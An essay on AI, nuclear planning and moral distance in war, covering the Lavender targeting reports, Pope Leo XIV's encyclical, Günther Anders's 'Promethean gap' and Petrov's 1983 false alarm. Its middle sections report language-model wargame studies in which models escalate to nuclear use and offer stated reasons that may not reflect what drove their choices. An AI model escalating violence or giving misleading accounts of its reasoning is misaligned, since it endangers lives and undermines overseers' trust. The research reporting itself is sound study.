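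Human review, which might have removed many of the mistakes, was often a "rubber stamp", according to one source in a passage that Longreads (2024) reproduces. The source said that officers spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was male. At that rate, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. The check would catch a woman whom the system had listed but would miss the shopkeeper. If the source was right, hardly anything about a man except his category could have changed the decision, so the abstraction was nearly complete even though the army had a file on every man it listed.

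The sources also said that in the first weeks of the war the army accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative Lavender had marked. Many of the strikes hit family homes, where the men were easiest to find.

The Israeli army disputed much of this. It said that the output was only advisory and that humans made the key decisions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). In a statement to the Guardian, it said that it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one, and that the supposed system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that officers assessed the expected civilian harm of each strike individually. Nover noted in *Israel's lethal AI* that the army did not deny that Lavender existed.

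The evidence for Abraham's account is serious but narrow. It rests on six unnamed intelligence sources, and Fortune could not verify what they said. The Guardian published its own report at the same time, but The Conversation notes that it used the same sources, so the two reports do not confirm each other. Part of the dispute may also be about words. An officer who approves a name after 20 seconds has made the decision in a formal sense, and both sides could be describing him. (Whether he is really in control is a question for the section on human agency.)

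Later reporting has supported some of the related claims. In December 2024 the New York Times, drawing on military records and interviews with more than 100 people, reported that an order of 7 October 2023 had let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike, and that the army often estimated how many people were in a building from phone use in the wider neighbourhood. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after its own review supported parts of a Guardian report that Israeli intelligence was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on the company's servers. This is evidence about the data available to the army, not about the quality of Lavender's scores. No independent audit of those scores seems to have been published.

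Other armed forces are moving in the same direction. *A Catholic Security Scholar's Case for Responsible Military AI* (Albert, 2026) cites reports that the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas previously a human initiated them. The revision also aims to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it, which would leave less time for anyone to read the file.

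### The Pope's call to disarm AI

The best-known moral objection to treating people this way comes from the Catholic Church. *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026) is an encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching, on the effects of AI on work, truth, freedom and war. In a passage that Albert quotes, Leo warns that AI makes conflict faster and more impersonal, turning defence into "threat prediction and thus reducing victims to data". He holds that nobody may entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems.

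"Threat prediction" describes the shopkeeper's case well. Armies have usually identified an enemy by what he is doing, such as carrying a weapon or giving orders, but an army that relies on a score can target a man for resembling other people. Leo's wider claim that AI "can only" make war quicker and more impersonal goes beyond the evidence, because it rules out any system that would help an army hold its fire.

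Leo XIV presented the encyclical at the Vatican on 25 May and said that artificial intelligence "needs to be disarmed" (Leo XIV, 2026, *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*). He connected this with the Church's long campaign for nuclear disarmament, arguing that any great technical power can affect people's lives and so requires moral judgment and public control. He said that disarming AI means freeing it from "logics that turn it into an instrument of domination, exclusion and death", and that AI, like nuclear energy, should serve everyone.

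This nuclear analogy is about responsibility, and it does not depend on AI being as destructive as the bomb. It works well at that level because both technologies give some people power over others, and that power creates the need for public control. But the word "disarmed" suggests something more definite than Leo describes. Inspectors can count the warheads that a state dismantles, whereas a targeting aid is made of ordinary software and records that a government could delete and rebuild within a day. Disarming AI in Leo's sense would mean changing what people use it for and who can hold them to account, and there would be no physical evidence, such as an empty silo, to confirm the change.

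The encyclical's demand that decisions be traceable is more practical. For a system like Lavender, an investigator would need the data about the target, the features that raised his score, the threshold on that day, the name of the officer who approved the strike and the time the officer spent on it. Armies could keep such records, and officers who knew that someone would read them might take longer than 20 seconds to approve a strike. But the records would help the next person on the list only if someone examined the mistakes and had the authority to stop the system.

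Maryann Cusimano Love, in *The Pope's Historic Encyclical* (Arms Control Association, 2026), connects the objection with the encyclical's image of the Tower of Babel, which stands for an ambition that treats people as data, performance and targets. On this view, even a target list with no wrong names would represent people in a way that Pope Leo thinks unworthy of them, so better software would not remove the objection.

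### The argument that better data can spare civilians

Albert, a Catholic and a professor of security studies, accepts that machines should not make the decision to kill, but denies that this rules out all use of AI in targeting. Software might identify targets more reliably, notice that civilians have just surrounded one, or allow a smaller strike in place of a larger one. All of these would give the people making the decision more information about who is likely to die, making those lives less abstract to them.

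*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a Pentagon institute in Hawaii, goes further. It argues that a commander who knowingly chooses a less discriminating human process over an available AI option that is more precise and tightly constrained accepts avoidable harm. He may feel blameless, but other people suffer that harm.

This is a good argument if the AI option is more precise. People also kill the wrong targets, through tiredness, fear or bad intelligence, so the software should be compared with the process it would replace. If officers working alone had put the shopkeeper on the list just as often, Lavender's 10% error rate would be no reason to prefer the officers.

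Software also changes the number of attacks, so a more precise system can still lead an army to attack more people by mistake. Suppose analysts produce 50 targets a month, of which 20% are wrong, and a new system produces 500, of which 10% are wrong. The error rate has halved, but the army now attacks 50 wrong people a month instead of 10. The extra strikes might also shorten the war, which would count in the system's favor. But one of Abraham's sources, quoted in The Conversation, described constant pressure to "bring us more targets", and an army under that pressure is likely to use a faster system to attack more people.

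Better data reduces civilian deaths only where the rules give commanders a reason to act on it. An estimate of 18 civilian deaths could lead one officer to cancel a strike and another to approve it because the limit is 20.

Albert admits that there is not enough evidence that military AI reduces civilian deaths, and thinks the wars in Gaza and Iran give more weight to the pope's warning. According to the New York Times, the Israeli army relaxed its limits on civilian harm at the start of the war in Gaza, so nobody can separate the effect of the software there from the effect of the new rules. A fair test would compare civilian deaths, per strike and in total, with and without the software under the same rules.

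In the meantime, Albert wants enforceable law that requires auditing and operational testing and defines "meaningful human control". He points out that the Pentagon's main directive on the subject requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without saying what is appropriate. The directive also concentrates on autonomous weapons, although an error can enter much earlier, when software compiles a list, and would then be very hard for the officer who approves the strike to spot.

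### Language models in simulated crises

A language model that advises on a crisis receives a written description of the situation, in which the people at risk appear only as words, if they appear at all. Researchers have tested how such models behave by having them play the leaders of countries in conflict.

For *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models in simulations where eight copies of the same model each ran a country. All five models showed some tendency to escalate, and on rare occasions models used nuclear weapons. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 without the later training meant to make a model helpful and safe. Its output justifying a nuclear attack included the argument that its country had the weapons and so should use them.

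That experiment had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have done better. Max Lamparth and colleagues, also in 2024, compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Overall, the models' choices showed considerable agreement with the experts', but they could be more aggressive and changed markedly with the details of the scenario. Telling a model that the players were pacifists, or aggressive sociopaths, did not significantly change its choices. A planner would therefore learn very little from such a model about how particular people would behave.

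Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer models and much longer games. In each game, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 3 Flash led each of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21. The models chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to full strategic nuclear war, adapted from Herman Kahn's 1960s escalation ladder. They saw descriptions of the options, without numbers to show which were more extreme.

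Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Nuclear-level actions also had a 5% to 15% chance of an "accident" that pushed them one to three rungs higher. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

Payne's results are easy to misreport because the word "nuclear" covers four different things in them:

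| Level | What it covers | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Signalling | Alerts, posturing and demonstrations | At least one side in every game, both sides in 95% |
| Battlefield use | Tactical nuclear weapons | 95% of games |
| Strategic threat | Threatening a large-scale nuclear attack | 76% of games |
| Strategic war | Carrying out such an attack | Three times in the tournament |

A headline that AI "went nuclear" in 95% of games is true of battlefield nuclear weapons, but many readers will imagine the destruction of cities. Only one of the three strategic attacks was deliberate, and Gemini chose it. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, which was raised to the maximum under the accident rule. Payne writes in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose strategic war, but he says clearly in the main text that it did not.

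The results also depended heavily on whether a game had a deadline. GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in games without one and lost every match against another model, but in games with a deadline it used them every time and won 75%. A safety test without a deadline would have made it look far more restrained than it was. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the change. The percentages are rough because there were only 21 games.

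None of the models chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when losing badly. The rules explain some of this. On each turn, the side that took the more extreme action usually gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. A human player who understood those rules and wanted to win might well have escalated too.

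### What simulated play can show about regard for life

Ankit Panda, who studies nuclear policy, and Andrew Reddie, an expert on wargames, think people have drawn the wrong lessons from such experiments. In *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* (2026), they argue that a wargame is a way to study human judgment under pressure, including the reasons players give afterwards. Games between language models produce data about language models and cannot show how a president would behave, and they consider it a category error to treat these games as a substitute for games with people.

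One proposed explanation for the escalation is that models learn from published writing about nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve far more than accepting defeat or ending a war. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private. A model trained on the public record would therefore learn mostly from the threats.

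This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the three companies presumably trained their models on much of the same strategic literature, and the models still behaved very differently. Payne suspects that later training on human preferences made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, and that a deadline could overcome this reluctance. Panda and Reddie describe his hypothesis as nearly the reverse, that this training encourages escalation. Nobody outside the companies can test either version properly, because the companies have not published enough about how they trained the models.

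Even as evidence about models, the games reveal little about regard for life, because civilian deaths did not affect who won. Payne's rules tracked territory and military forces, and a player could win after killing any number of people, so a model that ignored civilians may simply have been playing well. The strategists Carol Cohn described likewise concluded that an attacker with no missiles left was worse off, whatever had happened to the people in the other country.

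The models' stated reasons are more suggestive. GPT-5.2 described one nuclear attack as "strictly limited to military targets" and said it would avoid population centres. Gemini threatened to launch against the other side's population centres unless that side stopped fighting. The models therefore wrote about civilians differently, and GPT-5.2's choice of targets also reflected this difference. But the accident rule turned one of GPT-5.2's limited attacks into strategic war.

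A model's stated reason is weak evidence of what determined its choice. A model can write about sparing civilians because such sentences are common in the texts it learned from. Payne had the models write their assessments before they chose, so that the reasoning could influence the action, and Claude's stated limits matched its behaviour. But in the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 repeatedly identified a problem with its own play and then kept playing the same way.

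A better experiment would run the same crisis many times, with the same forces and territory, and vary only whether an attack would kill a thousand civilians or a million. If the model's choices stayed the same, the number of deaths would have had no influence on them, whatever the model wrote about restraint. Different choices would show that the number affects what the model does, which is the part of regard for life that matters most in an adviser, but not that the model cares about anyone. Human experts should play the same games, since we do not know how much the number would affect them either.

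### Whole populations and single names

Nuclear planners treated people in advance as whole populations, not as individuals. SIOP-62, the US nuclear war plan, put 108 million Soviet citizens at risk but contained no information about any particular one, and nothing a resident of Moscow did could have changed his place in it. The reported list from Lavender, the Israeli army's AI targeting system, was several thousand times smaller, and each entry was a particular man whose contacts and movements the army had on file. In principle this is a moral improvement, because the laws of war require armies to distinguish fighters from civilians, and a thermonuclear attack on a city cannot do that.

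The improvement depends on someone using the information. A score reduces a file to one number, and an officer who looks only at that number and the man's sex knows hardly more about him than the planners knew about a resident of Moscow. The two kinds of abstraction also have different causes. Nuclear planners left individuals out because their weapons could not kill selectively. The officers in Abraham's account could have read more of each file, but they had too many names to review in the time available.

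AI targeting can still reduce people to an aggregate number, as nuclear planning does. No individual score for the target's wife, children or neighbours affected the decision to strike. According to the New York Times, officers compared an estimate of their number, based on local phone use, with a limit. The army's detailed knowledge of the target made an attack on these people's homes more likely.

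Still, listing a man as a fighter makes a claim about him that can be false. Someone can check that claim, and could take the shopkeeper's name off the list before the strike. SIOP-62 allowed no such correction for a resident of Moscow, because the planners had targeted the city and did not need to know who lived there.

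## The gap between what people can make and what they can imagine

A nuclear war planner who knew every resident of Moscow by name still could not have grieved for all of them. The philosopher Günther Anders (1902–1992) thought this limit on human feeling helped explain how ordinary people could prepare to destroy whole cities. Anders was a German Jew who studied with Edmund Husserl and Martin Heidegger, fled the Nazis in 1933 and spent 14 years in the United States before settling in Vienna. The first volume of his main work came out in German in 1956 and in English only in 2025, as *The Obsolescence of the Human*.

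### The Promethean gap and Promethean shame

In Greek myth the Titan Prometheus steals fire from the gods and gives it to humans. Anders named two different ideas after him.

The Promethean gap is the distance between what humans can produce and what they can imagine, feel or answer for. *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence* (Dawsey, 2026) lists the four forms that Anders gave it: between making and imagining, between doing and feeling, between knowledge and conscience, and between a manufactured device and the human body. For example, engineers made a bomb a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody could feel a thousand times as much horror at it.

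Promethean shame is the embarrassment people feel when they compare themselves with their machines. Anders thought people were ashamed of having been born instead of made, because a factory can replace a machine's worn parts or produce a better model, while a person is stuck with the body and mind she has. Political Theology Network's *On the Soul and Its Discontents* illustrates this with the worker in Charlie Chaplin's film *Modern Times*, who cannot keep up with the assembly line and falls into the machine.

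The gap and shame can occur separately. A bomber pilot who is proud of his work may have no idea what it did to the people below. A translator who thinks a chatbot writes better than she does may feel ashamed even though she understands exactly what her work does. But shame can widen the gap, since people who distrust their own judgment are more likely to let a machine decide, and then have less reason to think about the result.

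### How people can kill without feeling that they did it

Anders set out his main argument in two short texts, *Reflections on the H Bomb* (1956) and *Commandments in the Atomic Age* (1957). Put in order, it runs:

1. A large undertaking divides the work among many people, each of whom knows only his own part and can do it conscientiously.
2. No single part is the decisive one, so nobody experiences the whole as his own action. Anders called such people "coagents".
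3. Even the person who takes the last step is far from the effect and mostly sets off what others have prepared.
4. Imagination and feeling have a limited capacity, which does not grow with the size of the effect.
5. Picturing the victims normally holds people back from killing. When there are too many to picture, this restraint disappears.
6. People can therefore help to kill a whole city without malice and without experiencing it as something they did.

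The history of the bomb illustrates the first two steps. The six women who helped set up the ENIAC computer's first problem did not know it concerned a hydrogen bomb, so each could do her work well with a clear conscience.

For the fourth step, Anders suggested that we can repent of one murder and perhaps imagine ten, but that killing 100,000 people causes no difficulty at all. His numbers are illustrative, but later experiments support the general idea. In *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic gave people $5 for filling in a survey, then invited them to donate some of it to fight hunger. People who read about one seven-year-old girl gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of people gave $1.14. Small donations are very different from mass killing, and a photograph differs from a table in more than the number of people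 it represents. But if feeling grew in proportion to the number of victims, the people who read the statistics should have given more.

The fifth step is the most important and the most doubtful. Anders wrote that the Nazis could carry out mass extermination because it exceeded the imagination of the people involved. But German units and their helpers shot well over a million Jews in eastern Europe, mostly at close range, and seeing their victims did not stop them. The same history also partly supports Anders, because the strain on the shooters was one reason the SS turned to gas. Distance makes mass killing easier, but people can do it at close range if they hate their victims, obey orders or fear their comrades' contempt.

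Roger Fisher proposed putting the nuclear launch codes beside a volunteer's heart, so that the president would have to kill the volunteer to get them. The proposal assumes that causing one visible death is harder than causing millions of unseen ones. Fisher's friends in the Pentagon were horrified, which suggests that they expected this too.

### Claude Eatherly

On 6 August 1945 Major Claude Eatherly commanded the *Straight Flush*, an aircraft that flew ahead to check the weather over Hiroshima. He reported that the bomber could attack its primary target. His job was small and technical, and he did not see the result because he was on his way back to base when the bomb exploded.

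Eatherly later tried to kill himself and spent time in a veterans' hospital in Waco, Texas. Anders wrote to him there in June 1959, and *Burning Conscience* (Eatherly and Anders, 1962) collects the correspondence that followed. According to Fuchs's *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*, Anders told Eatherly that the military had misused him as a screw in its machine, but that he had remained a human being, or become one again. By contrast, Paul Tibbets, who flew the plane that dropped the bomb, recalled that he had not come close to imagining its effect, and said that he never lost a night's sleep over it. In Anders's terms, Eatherly showed that a person could cross the gap that Tibbets, like most people, did not.

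Others have disputed Eatherly's story. Tibbets said Eatherly's mental troubles had begun before the end of the war. In *The Hiroshima Pilot* (1964), the journalist William Bradford Huie argued that reporters and campaigners, with Eatherly's help, had created the legend of a pilot driven mad by guilt. Huie argued that Eatherly's petty crimes and illness had other causes. Ronnie Dugger's *Dark Star* (1967) took Eatherly's remorse more seriously. Anders believed the authorities kept Eatherly in hospital because he spoke out against nuclear weapons.

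The letters are poor evidence of what Eatherly had felt in the 1940s. Anders's first one, available online as *Guenther Anders on the consequences of a technologically fully integrated world*, was already about Eatherly's "tragedy", before Eatherly had told him anything. Carolyn Taratko finds Anders a bit pedantic in the correspondence and Eatherly naïve. Eatherly was a patient who badly needed an ally, and he may well have come to describe his past in the terms that Anders, a confident philosopher, offered him, though this would not make his remorse false.

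If Huie was right, Anders loses his best example of someone who crossed the gap, but his argument that most people don't cross it is unaffected. A more serious problem is that Anders could explain any outcome, since he took Tibbets's calm as confirmation of the gap and Eatherly's torment as an inspiring exception. To test the theory, we would need to know how many of those who took part in the bombing felt remorse, and whether their remorse depended on how close they had been to its effects.

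### The letter to Eichmann's son

Adolf Eichmann organised the deportation of Jews to the extermination camps. At his trial in Jerusalem in 1961, he claimed to have been an instrument of his leaders. Anders had written in 1956 that blaming a mere participant for lacking a conscience made no more sense than calling a hand cowardly. By that argument, Eichmann's claim might have been a good defence.

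In 1964 Anders published *We Sons of Eichmann*, an open letter to Eichmann's eldest son, Klaus. He told Klaus that the problem his father represented was not over, because everyone now lived in a world of machines whose effects people could not imagine, and anyone might serve those machines without resistance. Anders had already linked the death camps with the bomb in his 1956 essay on the hydrogen bomb. He wrote that people had once known that all men are mortal, then learned from the camps that all men can be exterminated, and from the bomb that mankind as a whole can be. In the letter he urged Klaus to join the movement against nuclear weapons, and he wrote to him again in 1988 after getting no reply.

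Anders does not excuse the father in the letter. Fuchs quotes his judgment that Eichmann's guilt was "monstrous", because he could not be counted among the millions of workers whose narrow jobs had really stopped them from understanding what they were part of. This judgment corrects the argument of 1956. Division of labour excuses people only as far as it prevents them from knowing, so a clerk who stamps railway forms may have some excuse, but the man who plans the transports has none. Anders used the same test in the Eatherly letters to compare Eichmann, who used the machinery as a pretext for giving up his conscience, with Eatherly, who saw it as a danger to conscience.

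Eichmann is a poor example of the gap for another reason. In *Eichmann Before Jerusalem*, the historian Bettina Stangneth draws on 1957 interviews in Argentina in which he spoke of the killing with pride to a former member of the Waffen-SS. He seems to have wanted the result, so picturing it more vividly would probably not have stopped him. Anders's theory fits the train drivers and clerks much better, and he addressed the word "we" mainly to people in their position.

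### Schwarz and the weakening of moral capacities

Anders wrote about computers as well as bombs. In 1956 he complained that people had handed their conscience over to "electronic oracles", which could only weigh profit against loss, while the people who followed their answers disclaimed responsibility. His favourite example was the Korean War, in which, he claimed, a computer had taken decisions away from General Douglas MacArthur. This is wrong, or at least greatly overstated. President Truman and his advisers made the main decisions, including the decision to dismiss MacArthur.

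Elke Schwarz, a scholar of military technology and ethics, applied these ideas to AI in *Günther Anders in Silicon Valley* (2019). She argues that people must exercise their moral imagination so that their capacity for moral responsibility does not atrophy. In a later podcast interview with Christopher Hobson, she said that contemporary AI has turned the rift between our products and our moral imagination into "a steep abyss".

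Anders mainly argued that imagination and feeling had stayed roughly the same while human power grew. Schwarz adds that they may atrophy if people stop using them. If so, the gap could keep widening even if AI never got any better, whereas in Anders's argument it widens only because machines improve.

Two other recent essays, both published by Political Theology Network, extend Anders's ideas. *Technological Totalitarianism* takes up his fear that the whole world was turning into one machine, and points to the AI industry's demand for energy, water and personal data as signs of this. It uses his word "co-machinistic" for people who fit themselves to machines, but argues that he didn't think technology decides everything, because he always held humans responsible. *Günther Anders as Prophet* considers autonomous weapons programmed with the laws of war. During the My Lai massacre in Vietnam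 in 1968, the American pilot Hugh Thompson landed his helicopter between the villagers and the soldiers who were killing them. The essay questions whether we could ever know if a machine would do the same.

Writers who do not rely on Anders have reached similar conclusions. *The perfect technological storm* warns of "moral complacency", in which AI users stop taking responsibility for the decisions it leads to. Santa Clara University's *Artificial Intelligence, Decision-Making, and Moral Deskilling* suggests that AI may in many cases replace our capacity to make moral decisions.

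The University of Cape Town's *From Transcendence to Dependence* (2025) shows how this might happen in everyday life. Someone writing a difficult message to a man who has hurt her must imagine how he will read it, control her anger, and decide whether to retaliate, demand justice or offer peace. A chatbot can produce a polished version in seconds. If people develop moral judgment by practising it, and chatbots remove many chances to practise, people will probably get worse at it.

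The best evidence for this mechanism comes from a skill that is easier to measure. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. When these doctors later worked without it, they found growths in 22% of patients, down from 28% before they started using AI. The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. It also tested the ability to spot something on a screen, a task with a right answer. Moral judgment has no comparable score, and nobody can yet say whether it declines in the same way.

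People delegated moral work long before AI, to lawyers, priests and books of model letters. A chatbot is available at any hour for any decision, so it could take away far more of people's practice at moral decisions than those did. But the effect depends largely on whether people use it to replace their judgment or to challenge it. Someone writing a difficult message, for example, might ask the chatbot how the recipient is likely to feel, and think harder about that person as a result.

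### Effects that nobody can calculate

Officials found the effects of nuclear weapons hard to imagine but fairly easy to calculate. The distance R at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows with the cube root of the yield W:

R₂ / R₁ = (W₂ / W₁)^(1/3)

A bomb of 15 kilotons, like the one dropped on Hiroshima, destroys most ordinary houses within about 1.7 km. The radius of destruction grows with the cube root of the bomb's power, so a bomb of 15 megatons, which is 1,000 times as powerful, does the same within about 17 km, over an area 100 times as large. An official could work this out in a minute and still have no real idea of what it would be like. This is a pure case of the Promethean gap, because the official knows enough and only imagination and feeling fall short.

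Weapons designers knew roughly what a nuclear weapon would do to a city, though their calculations had limits. A 1954 test produced a larger explosion than expected, and scientists did not describe nuclear winter until the early 1980s, when the arsenals were already enormous.

AI developers know much less about their product. They can predict quite well how accurately a larger model will guess the next word in a text, but they cannot infer from this what the model will be able to do or how it will behave. They also cannot find out simply by looking inside the model. *Assessing deep learning* (Segessenmann et al., 2023) cautions that bold claims to have explained such models are often overstated.

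AI also creates a gap between making and knowing, which is not one of Anders's four. He wrote that modern people know more than they can feel, but the makers of AI can also produce more than they know. This weakens his remedy. Anders wanted people to widen their moral imagination through repeated effort, which he compared to spiritual exercises, until they could grasp what they were doing. This makes sense when the effect is known, but otherwise people may train themselves to picture the wrong disaster. Someone who has spent years imagining a robot uprising may be no better prepared for a pandemic that a chatbot helped to start. Tests and careful monitoring have to come first, so that people have something accurate to imagine.

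Anders's complaint about nuclear tests applies more directly to AI. He refused to call the tests experiments because an experiment stays inside the laboratory, and fallout from the 1954 test contaminated Japanese fishermen. A company that learns what its model can do partly by releasing it to millions of people is also testing outside the laboratory. The harm may be far smaller, but the people affected have not agreed to take part either.

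### A threat inside thinking

However frightening the bomb is, people can think about it with mental faculties it has not affected. AI can take over some of the thinking by summarising the evidence, suggesting a decision and drafting the reasons for it. Someone who asks a chatbot how much to worry about AI is relying on the technology she is trying to judge. If her judgment has weakened, she may also be less able to notice.

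Anders would have said that the bomb also affects how people think. He believed that instruments carry their own "maxims", or principles of action, which their users adopt without noticing. He wrote that a senior nuclear official who examined his conscience would find nothing particularly evil there, and ought to examine his weapons instead. Carol Cohn's experience of learning the strategists' language shows how people can absorb a weapon's maxims. But the bomb influenced her thinking through people who talked about it, whereas a chatbot answers the user directly.

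Anders's 1956 book also discusses radio and television, which are a closer precedent for AI. He argued that broadcasts give people a ready-made picture of the world and so turn the audience into a product too. He later partly changed his mind. In a preface to a later edition, which Fuchs quotes, Anders conceded that television pictures of the Vietnam War had shaken millions of Americans and helped bring about the protests against the war. He wrote that these pictures were worse than seeing the events in person but better than nothing.

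If television could widen people's moral imagination, AI might too. It could turn an estimate of 100,000 deaths into an account of what would happen on one street, a scale small enough for people to respond emotionally. But it could equally produce a moving account of something false.

A nuclear war could kill millions of people in an afternoon, and nobody could undo it. A decline in judgment from relying on chatbots would kill nobody by itself, and it would be so gradual that no single use would seem to matter. It would be harder to notice but easier to reverse, since people who have lost a skill can often regain it with practice. In Toby Ord's terms, it would be a risk factor rather than a catastrophe in itself.

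### Exaggeration, power and fear

Academic philosophers in the 1950s dismissed Anders as imprecise and alarmist, and he openly used exaggeration as a method. *Günther Anders as Prophet* defends him, arguing that he had to exaggerate to make the gap visible. This is a reasonable defence, because the gap consists largely of things people fail to feel, and a measured description might leave them just as unmoved. But exaggeration cannot show how large the gap is. It also led Anders to make false claims, such as that nobody can count as the agent when a state drops a bomb, even though someone gives the order. His argument can hold without such claims, because there is already good reason to worry if feeling grows much more slowly than the number of victims and dividing up work makes it easier to do harm.

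Dawsey, a historian who admires Anders, objects that Anders treats humanity as a single agent and loses sight of who holds power. Anders thought it absurd to distinguish a middle-class atom bomb problem from a proletarian one. But workers did not decide to build the bomb, and the people who label data for an AI company do not decide what it releases. Blaming a universal human weakness also leaves out profit and competition, which may be stronger reasons why companies build AI than any failure of imagination.

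Anders gave his best answer to this in *Commandments in the Atomic Age*, where he said of the people in control that "they too are 'we'". He meant that although they have more power, they can imagine the end of the world no better than anyone else, and he used this to attack their privileges. If generals and politicians have no special ability to grasp what they are deciding, they have no right to keep the decision to themselves. The same argument works against the head of an AI company who says that the public does not understand the technology well enough to have a say. But it does not show how the public could get a say, and widening everyone's imagination would leave the same few people in charge.

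A further objection is that people do fear both technologies, so they must be able to imagine the harm these could do. In 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on and around a town in Kansas. Ronald Reagan, who saw it before the broadcast, wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that abolished a whole class of missiles. Nobody can show that the film led to the treaty, but it evidently helped a man who could order a nuclear attack imagine what one would do.

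Anders had already replied to this kind of objection in 1957. He called his own time the "Age of Inability to Fear" and dismissed talk of an age of fear as a cliché that kept people from feeling a fear equal to the danger. He thought people were occasionally overwhelmed, then went back to normal life, telling themselves that the bomb was a matter for experts. The Brooklyn Rail's *Welcome to the Anderscene* (2024) stresses that the fear he wanted, unlike panic, was rational and meant to guide action.

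His reply is convincing in that most people do not stay afraid for long. But if any amount of fear counts as too little, nothing could prove him wrong. A fairer test is whether fear changes what people do. By that standard, *The Day After* is evidence against the idea that people are incapable of adequate fear. It also supports his belief that imagination can be stretched, because it showed a war through a few families in one place.

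This test is harder to apply to AI. A researcher who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 5% and goes to work on AI the next morning may be unable to feel what the number means. But she may instead believe that her work makes extinction less likely, or she may not really believe the number. Only the first explanation would be an example of the Promethean gap. It would help to ask her what she would do differently if the chance were 50%. If she could think of nothing and could not explain why, Anders's diagnosis would look much more plausible.

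## Three meanings of the loss of human agency

Günther Anders thought that people could no longer grasp what they were doing. A different worry is that people are no longer really the ones acting. Human agency is the capacity of people to understand, decide, refuse and answer for what they do. Someone who says that nuclear weapons or AI have taken this capacity away may mean that people have too little time to decide, that nobody will answer for the result, or that a machine acts in their place. One of these claims can be true without the others. A president with six minutes to decide whether to retaliate has very little time, but everybody would know who gave the order. A company that leaves software running unattended overnight lets a machine act in its place, but it may have had months to think about that decision.

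### Six minutes

Launch on warning means firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has landed. It appeals to a state that keeps missiles in silos, because the enemy knows where the silos are and could destroy them. The United States keeps the option open without committing to use it, and most analysts think Russia does too.

A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the two countries. Former officers, notably Bruce Blair, who once served in a Minuteman launch crew, have described how Americans would spend that time. The sequence is roughly as follows, though the exact minutes vary between accounts:

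| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Enemy missiles leave their silos |
| 1 | Satellites detect the heat of the engines |
| 1–4 | Warning officers judge whether the signal is real |
| 4–8 | Officers get the president and senior commanders onto a call |
| 8–14 | The president hears the options and decides |
| 14–17 | The president proves his identity and the order goes out |
| 17–20 | Crews check the order and launch |
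| 30 | The first enemy warheads arrive |

The president gets about six of the 30 minutes to decide, and Blair thought the briefing on the options might last only 30 seconds. A missile from a submarine close to the American coast could hit Washington in 10 to 15 minutes. The steps before the president's decision take eight minutes and sending the order takes three, which would leave at most four minutes to decide and possibly none.

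AI could lengthen or shorten the president's time to decide. If software cut the warning officers' work from three minutes to a few seconds, and they trusted it, the president would have nearly nine minutes. But Karim (2026), in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*, reports the Mexican diplomat Braulio Fausto's warning that AI's speed could leave less time for decisions and fewer chances to calm a crisis. The minutes saved may not go to the president, because a military that can assess an attack faster may plan to respond faster. A rival who expects this will feel that it has less time too.

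The flight time of a missile is a matter of physics, but the rush to launch before it lands is a matter of policy. A government that trusts its submarines to survive can wait for the explosions, or their absence, and then take hours to decide. Nobel laureates who met in Chicago in July 2025 asked nuclear states to allow more time for such decisions, according to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*

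People who supervise AI agents run short of time simply because the agents act faster than people can check them. An agent that takes one action every five seconds takes 5,760 in an eight-hour day, and someone who spent 30 seconds checking each action would need 48 hours. Since no missile is on its way, the company using the agent could slow it down or make it wait for approval before doing anything irreversible, but it usually won't want to, because it bought the agent to save time.

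### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker south of Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable, but Petrov reported a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for the flames of rocket engines.

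Petrov later gave several reasons. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he knew the satellite system was new and had faults, and the ground radars had detected nothing. He also said he was never certain and put the odds at about even.

Some invented figures show why his reasons mattered. Suppose that the chance of a real attack that night was 1 in 10,000 and that the satellites were sure to detect one. Suppose also that they had a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a false alarm like this. The probability that the attack was real is then

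0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.001) ≈ 9%

If only one real attack in 50 would begin with just five missiles, the 0.0001 becomes 0.000002 and the probability falls to about 0.2%. The satellite data could not show how likely America was to attack or how it would probably do so. Petrov judged both from what he knew of the world outside the bunker.

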